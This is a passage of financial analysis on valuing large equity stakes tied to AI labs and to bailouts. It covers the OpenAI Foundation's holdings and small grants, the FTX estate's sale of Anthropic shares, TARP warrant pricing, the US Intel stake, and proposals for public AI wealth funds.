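Selling some shares may also lower the value of the rest. Suppose the Foundation sells a tenth of its $140 billion in shares and the price falls by 5%, because buyers suspect that a holder that appoints the board knows something they don't. It collects $13.3 billion, but its remaining shares lose $6.3 billion on paper. A schedule announced well in advance would reduce that suspicion, because the Foundation would have chosen the sale dates before it knew the news.

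Unlike most founders, the Foundation could sell shares without giving up any control, because its power to appoint OpenAI's directors comes from a separate class of stock, Class N. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights, but it doesn't limit sales of ordinary shares. Aguilar and Bracy consider this a danger to other investors, because the company could end up controlled by a charity with no financial stake in it. Mowshowitz worries instead that a nonprofit that gives up its financial rights tends to lose its control rights later.

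The Foundation's percentage will fall as OpenAI issues new shares, whether or not the Foundation sells any of its own. Rolfes cites projections that OpenAI will use up about $665 billion of cash through 2030. If it raised half of that by selling shares at an average valuation of $1.5 trillion, the Foundation's 22% would fall to about 17%. The Foundation loses no money from this if the new investors pay a fair price, but a forecast of its future wealth that multiplies OpenAI's future value by 26% will be too high.

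### $41 million in grants

The nonprofit gave $7.5 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 organisations. The 2025 grants equalled 0.02% of the stake's year-end value, though the Foundation had held its shares for only two months by then. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called them "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

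The Foundation has pledged much more, an initial $25 billion for health research and for protection against AI's risks, but OpenAI wouldn't give the Chronicle a timetable. By March 2026 the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, according to the Longterm Wiki.

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from two rules that apply to private foundations such as the Gates Foundation. Private foundations have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. On $167 billion that would be $8.4 billion, about 200 times what the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025. A private foundation would also have to reduce a stake of this kind, because US law generally limits the combined holdings of a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting stock. The OpenAI Foundation's agreement with California sets no minimum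 for grants either.

A 5% payout rule would be awkward for an asset this volatile. If the shares lost 80% of their value just after the Foundation had calculated its payment, it would owe a quarter of what it had left. Private foundations can reduce a similar problem by averaging asset values over the year and spreading out payments. The difficulty of selling shares can explain a slow start, but not grants as small as those of 2025, because $1 billion is only about half a percent of a $190 billion stake.

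### FTX sells its Anthropic shares

The bankruptcy estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had the opposite problem because its managers had to sell. Before FTX collapsed in November 2022, the group had put about $500 million into Anthropic, and in early 2024 the estate still held 7.84% of the company. Some customers argued that FTX had bought the shares with their stolen money. The estate and these customers agreed to leave that question for later, and in February 2024 Delaware bankruptcy judge John Dorsey allowed the estate to sell the shares.

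| 2024 | Shares | Price per share | Total | Largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 29.5 million | $30 | $884 million | A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, for about $500 million |
| June | 15 million | $30 | $452 million | The venture firm G Squared, for about $135 million |

The estate received $1.34 billion in all, about 2.7 times what FTX had paid. Other buyers in March included the trading firm Jane Street, funds run by Fidelity, and the Ford Foundation, a permanent charity.

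Anthropic's shares must have been split between early 2024 and the listing, with each old share becoming several new ones. FTX's percentage implies that Anthropic had about 570 million shares in early 2024, compared with 18 billion at the listing on a fully diluted count, and shares issued to new investors and staff can account for only a small part of that increase. Multiplying the 44.5 million shares by the listing price of $83 therefore gives a figure that is far too low, $3.7 billion.

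Tracking the estate's percentage stake is safer. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $13 billion at $183 billion that September. Those two rounds, the two in 2026 and the listing would have cut the estate's 7.84% stake to about 5.4%, worth $81 billion at the listing price. That is an upper estimate, because convertible notes and staff shares diluted everyone further. If they reduced the stake by another third, it would have been worth about $54 billion, and if they halved it, about $41 billion. The FTX estate therefore sold its stake for $1.34 billion, when it would have been worth 30 to 60 times as much two and a half years later.

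### Was the sale a mistake in 2024?

The price was reasonable at the time. At $30 a share, the whole company was worth about $17 billion, 8% less than the $18.4 billion at which venture investors were reportedly valuing it. That is a small discount for a large block of unlisted shares from a seller known to be in liquidation. About two dozen buyers took part in March, and the estate got the same price three months later.

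The later gain doesn't prove that the buyers underpaid. At a 12% discount rate, $1.34 billion is a fair price for a 3% chance of $54 billion and a 97% chance of nothing. Someone who thought in 2024 that the chance was 10% should have kept the stake. But people remember the Anthropic sale because of how it turned out, and a policy of waiting would also have applied to FTX's hundreds of other venture investments.

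The estate's duties were a stronger reason to sell than the price. Creditors in a bankruptcy are owed fixed sums, and once they have been paid with interest, anything left goes to lower-ranking claimants and then to the owners. Suppose an estate owes $10 billion and has $9.5 billion in cash, plus shares it could sell for $1 billion. If it sells, the creditors are paid in full. If it waits, the shares have a 30% chance of being worth $5 billion and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. Waiting is worth more on average, at $1.5 billion, but the creditors lose $500 million if the shares become worthless, and most of the gain goes to others if they rise. The creditors' gains are limited, like those of OpenAI's capped investors, but the creditors don't have the high potential return that persuaded those investors to take the risk.

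This argument was weaker by June. In May 2024 the estate estimated it would have $14.5 billion to $16.3 billion to distribute, against debts of about $11.2 billion. It no longer needed the last $452 million of Anthropic shares to repay what customers had lost, although the money still helped pay them interest.

The estate could have put some shares in a trust and given creditors tradable rights to the proceeds, so that those who wanted cash could sell and the rest could wait. Keeping a tenth of the Anthropic stake would have cost the creditors $134 million at first and produced about $5.4 billion by the listing, four times what the estate got for the whole stake. But a trust has running costs, and the lawyers would have had to settle who owned the gains. If the shares had lost their value, the liquidator would also have had trouble defending the decision to keep them to creditors who had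 already lost money once.

### Selling gradually or holding on

A permanent charity has no creditors waiting for a fixed sum, so it can take risks that FTX's estate couldn't, but it still has a duty to invest prudently. Most US states, including California and Delaware, require charities to diversify their investments unless special circumstances mean that a concentrated holding serves their purposes better. Assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its mission are exempt. The OpenAI Foundation could easily argue that this exemption covers its Class N stock, which gives it control, but it would be harder to argue this for ordinary shares that the Foundation doesn't need in order to appoint the board.

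A simple calculation shows what a concentrated stake risks. Suppose OpenAI's shares return 12% a year on average with a volatility of 60%, and a diversified portfolio returns 8% with a volatility of 15%. The Foundation starts with $140 billion and, to keep things simple, makes no grants for 15 years:

| | Mean | Median | Chance of ending below $140 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every share | $767 billion | $52 billion | 67% |
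| Diversify at once | $445 billion | $376 billion | 4% |

Holding every share yields more wealth on average but much less in most futures. Even at 40% volatility, the median is only $231 billion. A charity that cared only about its expected wealth would hold, but charities usually fund their best projects first, so the last $100 billion of a $10 trillion fortune would probably do less good than the first.

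A better argument for holding some of the shares is that the futures in which OpenAI becomes enormously valuable are probably also those in which AI disrupts the most lives. A charity that pays for protection against AI's harms would have the most to do in those futures. The households in Andrew Chen's model buy AI shares as insurance for a similar reason. The argument applies to only part of the Foundation's programme, since a higher OpenAI share price doesn't make disease research more useful.

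Keeping its stake also gives the Foundation a financial interest in decisions that it is supposed to make on other grounds. If its safety committee halted a model's release and this took 10% off OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose $14 billion, more than 300 times its grants for 2025. Directors must ignore shareholders' interests in such decisions, which would be easier if the Foundation had less to lose. Members of Aguilar and Bracy's coalition want it to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. Taylor presents the link between the Foundation's wealth and OpenAI's value as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to give as OpenAI succeeds.

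Gradual selling is a compromise between these arguments. If the Foundation sold a tenth of its remaining shares every year, using half of the proceeds for grants and investing the other half elsewhere, it would still have 35% of its shares after ten years. If the share price had risen tenfold by then, the remaining shares would be worth three and a half times the original stake. If OpenAI failed in the tenth year, the Foundation would already have sold about 60% of its shares. A charity also pays little or no tax on its gains, which removes one of the main reasons founders give for not selling. FTX's two sales were only three months apart, so they didn't spread the risk in this way.

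The best-known example of a charity that kept a concentrated stake is the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark. Through a holding company, it owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk and controls about 77% of the votes. Sales of diabetes and weight-loss drugs made the foundation one of the richest charities in the world, and it would have missed much of that gain if it had steadily diversified. But Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than 60% of their value between mid-2024 and the end of 2025.

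The Danish foundation could keep making grants through that fall without selling shares at low prices, because Novo Nordisk pays dividends and the holding company has other investments. Critics told the Chronicle that the Danish foundation also has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants. OpenAI pays no dividends, so its Foundation would have to sell more shares to fund the same grants if the price fell. The Foundation could raise $10 billion by selling about 5% of its stake at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, but it would have to sell more than a fifth if OpenAI were worth $200 billion.

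## Governments as shareholders: bank warrants, Intel and proposals for AI labs

A government that owns shares in a company usually also taxes and regulates it, and sometimes buys its products, which makes the government's stake harder to price than one held by a charity. The best-documented American attempt to price such a stake began in 2008, when Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) during the financial crisis.

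By June 2009 the US Treasury had put more than $240 billion into over 600 banks. In return it received preferred shares, which worked much like loans at 5% a year, and warrants to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price. *TARP Repayments, Including the Repurchase of Stock Warrants* (Congressional Oversight Panel, 2009) sets out the terms. A listed bank's warrants lasted ten years and covered shares worth 15% of the Treasury's investment. The fixed price was the bank's average share price over the 20 trading days before the deal.

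If the Treasury put $1 billion into a bank whose shares cost $10, its warrants would let it buy 15 million shares at that price. If the share price rose to $30, the warrants would be worth at least $300 million. If it stayed below $10 for ten years, they would be worth nothing, but the bank would still owe the $1 billion.

A bank that had repaid the Treasury could buy back its warrants at fair market value. The bank proposed a price, and if the Treasury objected and they couldn't agree, each side chose an appraiser. If the two appraisers disagreed, they chose a third, and the price was normally the average of their three valuations. The Treasury had to accept the result, but the bank could decline to buy and try again later, so it could wait for a low appraisal.

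### Two valuations of the same warrants

The Panel valued the Treasury's whole portfolio of warrants with the Black-Scholes formula, adjusted for dividends and for the new shares that exercising the warrants would create. It published three figures for July 2009, which differed only in the volatility assumed: $4.7 billion, $8.1 billion and $12.3 billion. For the middle figure, the Panel mostly used the volatility implied by the prices of traded options on the banks' shares.

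The warrants that depended most on a big rise in the share price were the hardest to value. Citigroup's shares had fallen to a fraction of its warrants' exercise price, and the Panel's estimates of what those warrants were worth ranged from $70 million to $1.03 billion.

The Treasury combined option models with quotes from investors, an analysis of each bank and an outside appraisal. It also measured volatility differently, averaging 60-day volatilities over ten years, which gives less weight to a crisis. If a share has a volatility of 20% for nine years and 100% for one, the average is 28%, but the volatility of the ten years as a whole is about 37% because large price moves count for more. With the Treasury's measure, the Panel's own model gave $5.5 billion instead of $8.1 billion.

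The Treasury then discounted warrants that would be hard to sell by up to 50%. The Panel applied no discount, since a government that can hold a warrant for ten years doesn't have to sell it. That is a good argument about the warrants' value to the Treasury, but the contracts called for fair market value, and a private buyer might well have wanted a discount.

By early July 2009, eleven small banks had bought back their warrants from the Treasury for $18.7 million, or 66% of the Panel's best estimate of $28.2 million. The ratio ranged from 38% for Sun Bancorp to 118% for FirstMerit. The Panel calculated that the same shortfall on the whole portfolio would cost taxpayers up to $2.7 billion, but warned against assuming this would happen. The eleven sales covered less than a quarter of 1% of the portfolio, and small banks' warrants are harder to sell.

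The large banks did turn out differently. Six of them accounted for about 70% of the portfolio's estimated value:

| Bank | Panel's range, July 2009 | Panel's best estimate | Treasury received | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $940–1,250 million | $940 million | $1,100 million | To the bank, July 2009 |
| Morgan Stanley | $800–1,310 million | $870 million | $950 million | To the bank, August 2009 |
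| JPMorgan Chase | $660–1,560 million | $1,020 million | $950 million | Auction, December 2009 |
| Bank of America | $430–1,850 million | $1,130 million | $1,566 million | Auctions, March 2010 |
| Wells Fargo | $340–1,480 million | $1,020 million | $849 million | Auction, May 2010 |
| Citigroup | $70–1,030 million | $560 million | $312 million | Auctions, January 2011 |

The six brought in about $5.7 billion, compared with best estimates of $5.5 billion. Share prices moved between the estimates and the sales, so the close match is partly luck. The Panel had suggested public auctions, in which banks could bid against outsiders, because then nobody would have to agree on a volatility estimate.

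### Intel, August 2025

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. Bloomberg Government's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) put the stake at 9.9% of the fully diluted shares. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, so the government paid 17% less than the market price for shares worth $10.7 billion.

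The government bought its Intel shares with money already meant for the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a related programme for secure chips. The shares cost taxpayers nothing extra if Intel would have met the grant conditions and collected all the money anyway, but $4.4 billion if it would have collected only half. GovCon Wire reported that the government also dropped its rights to share in profits and to claw back money under earlier grants. An appraiser should count those rights as part of the price.

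The government's full holding of about 433 million Intel shares is worth $21.7 billion at $50 a share and $43.3 billion at $100. But 158.7 million of those shares went into escrow, to be released as Intel receives the money for secure chips. If some of that money never arrives, the government gets half of the corresponding shares free and loses the rest, so it could end up with as few as 354 million shares.

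The government also received a five-year warrant for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry, which makes chips for Intel and other companies, falls below 51%. Without that condition, the warrant would have been worth about $3.2 billion in August 2025, assuming a volatility of 50% and an interest rate of 4%. If the chance of Intel giving up control was 10%, and unrelated to the share price, the warrant was worth about $0.3 billion.

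This warrant works more like a penalty than an investment, because it is meant to deter Intel from selling the foundry. If Intel sold it when Intel's shares were trading at $50, the government could buy $12 billion of shares for $4.8 billion, at the other shareholders' expense.

### How a state can change the value of what it owns

Intel warned its shareholders that the government's stake might reduce the company's value. Intel made 76% of its sales outside the United States in 2024, and other countries might restrict a company partly owned by the US government. Potential partners might avoid deals with Intel. Government bodies that had given it grants might ask for shares instead. The government also has to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which makes it harder for other shareholders to replace the directors.

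Government ownership can also raise a company's value, because lenders and customers may expect the state to rescue the company or favour it with contracts. For an AI lab, the net effect depends mostly on how ownership affects the best outcomes. The hypothetical lab described earlier is worth $240 billion today, with an 80% chance of failing, a 19% chance of being worth $500 billion in eight years and a 1% chance of being worth $50 trillion. If investors expect the state to rescue the lab in one of every eight failures, leaving its shares worth $100 billion, its value today rises by $4 billion. If foreign governments keep the lab out of their markets because it is state-owned, and this cuts the value of both good outcomes by a fifth, its value today falls by $48 billion.

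The market price of the shares already reflects the effects of state ownership, such as friendlier regulation, but only while investors expect the state to keep its stake. Someone who buys the state's shares doesn't get the friendlier regulation. An appraiser who multiplies the government's holding by the quoted price may therefore be including value that would disappear when the government sold.

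### Who wants the public to own AI shares

In June 2026, US politicians on the right and the left called for public stakes in AI labs. President Donald Trump said the federal government might take stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), which also described Anthropic as "sitting it out".

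OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a "Public Wealth Fund" among its policy ideas. The fund would cover every citizen, including people with no investments (Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI would donate between 1% and 5% of its shares, so taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for them (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% too.

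At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares to give away that stake, every existing holder would lose 5% of the value of their holding. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose stake is worth about $190 billion, would lose $9.5 billion, more than a fifth of the total.

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill of 18 June would go much further, giving the public a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) reported that it would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales. They would pay a one-off tax in shares instead of cash. The president would choose seven commissioners to run the fund, subject to the Senate's approval, and they could use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions, according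 to Newsday. The plan includes yearly payments to the public and money for housing and other needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

Sanders estimates that the fund, which would own half of the companies, would be worth $7 trillion, so the companies together must be worth $14 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were worth about $3.6 trillion in June, and half of that is $1.8 trillion, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies. The estimate also assumes that the tax wouldn't change the companies' total value. If the tax discouraged investment and that value fell by a fifth, the public's half would be worth $5.6 trillion.

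The planned payment of $1,000 a year to every American would cost about $350 billion a year, or 5% of the fund. Sanders expects dividends to cover this, but OpenAI pays none. To raise the money by selling shares, the fund would have to sell almost three times as much every year as Anthropic sold in its listing and the accompanying private sale.

Sanders told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* emphasised how much power seven people would have. In the autumn, Zuckerman was sceptical of the labs' motives in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggesting that they may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

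Some governments already own shares in AI companies, bought as ordinary investors. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. A Mubadala company bought Anthropic shares from the FTX estate. If it kept them all, they were worth roughly $15 billion to $30 billion at the listing price. According to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, some of the largest US public pension plans also stand to gain from Anthropic. Those gains would support the pensions of teachers and other public workers, whereas a national fund would pay everyone.

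### Four ways to own part of one lab

The table compares four ways a government could share in the invented lab's success. Each would pay the public about $5 trillion if the lab transformed the economy. The table leaves out later share sales and assumes that investors value the lab at 25 times its yearly profit.

| Design | Public pays now | Lab fails (80%) | Lab is worth $500 billion (19%) | Lab is worth $50 trillion (1%) |
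|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10% at the market price | $24 billion | $0 | $50 billion | $5 trillion |
| Warrant for 10% at ten times today's price | The warrant's price, if any | $0 | $0 | $4.8 trillion |
| Pledge of a fifth of yearly profit above $1 trillion | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5 trillion |
| 10% in return for public support | Support costing $12 billion | $0 | $50 billion | $5 trillion |

Buying shares is the simplest option, but it makes the public rely on today's price being right. If the chance of the top outcome is 0.5% instead of 1%, the lab is worth $139 billion and the state has paid $24 billion for shares worth $14 billion. The state also has an 80% chance of losing the whole $24 billion.

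A warrant costs less and pays only in the best future, but its estimated value depends heavily on the valuation method. With the lab's own probabilities and a 12% discount rate, the warrant in the table is worth $19 billion. The Black-Scholes formula gives about $5 billion at 60% volatility, because it assigns a much lower probability to a rise to $50 trillion. A state that receives a warrant in return for something else, as the Treasury did from the banks, needs to know which valuation it is accepting. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's warrant also depends on the method.

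The pledge doesn't require a valuation today. It resembles the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. Under that clause, an AI company would promise to give away part of any profits extremely large compared with the world economy. Supporters argue that companies might agree because they would probably never have to pay.

Such a promise can be expensive, though, for a lab with a fat-tailed value. The pledge in the table has a 99% chance of costing nothing, but it is worth $20 billion today, or 8% of the lab's value. Investors who understand this will pay 8% less for the lab's shares. A tax on very large profits would cost them the same but wouldn't need their consent.

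A pledge also means arguing later about a lab's profit instead of now about its value. A lab that owed the public a fifth of its profit above $1 trillion could try to report that profit in a foreign subsidiary, spend it on more research or split itself into several companies that each stayed below the threshold. A split is less of a risk to a shareholder, because shares in the old company normally become shares in all the new ones.

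A government that takes shares in return for support has to value both the shares and the support. If a lab's owners willingly give up shares worth $24 billion for electricity and land that cost the state $12 billion, the support must be worth at least $24 billion to them. The state should then ask whether another lab would have offered more.

Public support can also create value that goes mostly to other shareholders. Suppose it raises the chance of the top outcome from 1% to 1.1%. The lab's value rises by $20 billion, but the state's 10% stake gains only $2 billion.

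In 1980 the US government guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler and received warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each, when the shares traded at about $5. Chrysler recovered, and in 1983 it bought the warrants back at auction for $311 million. The Panel pointed out that nobody had estimated the cost of the guarantee beforehand, so it is impossible to say whether the government made a profit. The $311 million would be a good return if the expected cost was $100 million but a poor one if it was $500 million.

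### Why a state may value the tail differently

The US government already has a claim on every American lab's profits through the 21% corporate tax, without having to buy shares. In the $50 trillion future, the hypothetical lab earns $2 trillion a year after tax. If it pays the full rate, the government receives about $530 billion a year in tax. At the same multiple of 25, that income would be worth about $13 trillion, more than twice the value of a 10% stake.

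A 10% stake would add $200 billion a year. The government could raise the same amount by increasing the lab's tax rate from 21% to 29%. The main difference is that existing shareholders would bear the cost of a tax increase, whereas they would be compensated if the government bought their shares. A stake would also give the public a share of profits that arise abroad and escape US tax.

The state would also have to pay for much of the disruption. If AI replaced a large part of the workforce, income tax receipts would fall just as more people needed help. A 1% chance of $5 trillion is worth $20 billion today, but $40 billion if an extra dollar would then be worth twice as much to the public. Andrew Chen's paper on AI shares adds that growth on that scale could pay even for very wasteful transfers.

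The case for owning shares is stronger for a country without a frontier lab. Its workers could lose their jobs to AI while most of the tax on the labs' profits goes to the United States. Shares may be the only claim on those profits that such a country can buy.

A state can also wait longer than most investors, but the Treasury's policy was to sell its bank holdings as soon as practicable. In 2009 it sold JPMorgan's warrants for $10.75 each, and they were worth about $60 each when they expired in 2018. One set of Bank of America warrants, which it had sold for $2.55 each, expired worthless in the same month. The Treasury would have made much more by keeping the JPMorgan warrants, but only by continuing to bear the risk of a loss.

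A state's ability to borrow cheaply does not justify discounting risky profits at the interest rate on its own debt. That rate is low because taxpayers will cover the government's losses, and they would also bear the risk of the lab failing. Using a 4% rate would make the hypothetical lab look worth $435 billion instead of $240 billion, so the state would pay 81% more than private buyers for the same chance of success.

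### Regulator, buyer and owner

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the problem of regulatory conflicts. If a new safety rule took 10% off OpenAI's value, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion, which is small for the US budget. Under the Sanders bill, a rule that took 10% off the value of every AI company would cost the fund $700 billion and could cut each person's yearly payment from $1,000 to $900, giving voters a reason to oppose the rule.

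Supporters of public ownership answer that it also gives the public a say, and Sanders wants the fund to have votes for that purpose. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of government stakes. Votes can help a state stop a dangerous project, but they don't remove its financial reason to allow one. A fund without votes, run separately from the regulator, would reduce the conflict of interest but give up that control.

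Political pressure can also distort the price, because a company may not feel free to refuse a government that controls its export licences. The distortion can also favour the company, if officials who want to help it accept a low price. For a listed lab, anyone can compare the deal with the market price on the day. For an unlisted one such as OpenAI, the government could limit itself to buying alongside independent investors who pay cash on the same terms.

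The last objection is that a national AI fund would concentrate the public's risk. If AI shares fell by 60%, as Novo Nordisk's did, a payment of 5% of the fund's value would drop from $1,000 to $400. Tax receipts and pension funds would probably shrink at the same time. Norway's oil fund was designed to avoid this problem by investing the income from one national industry in small stakes in thousands of companies abroad.
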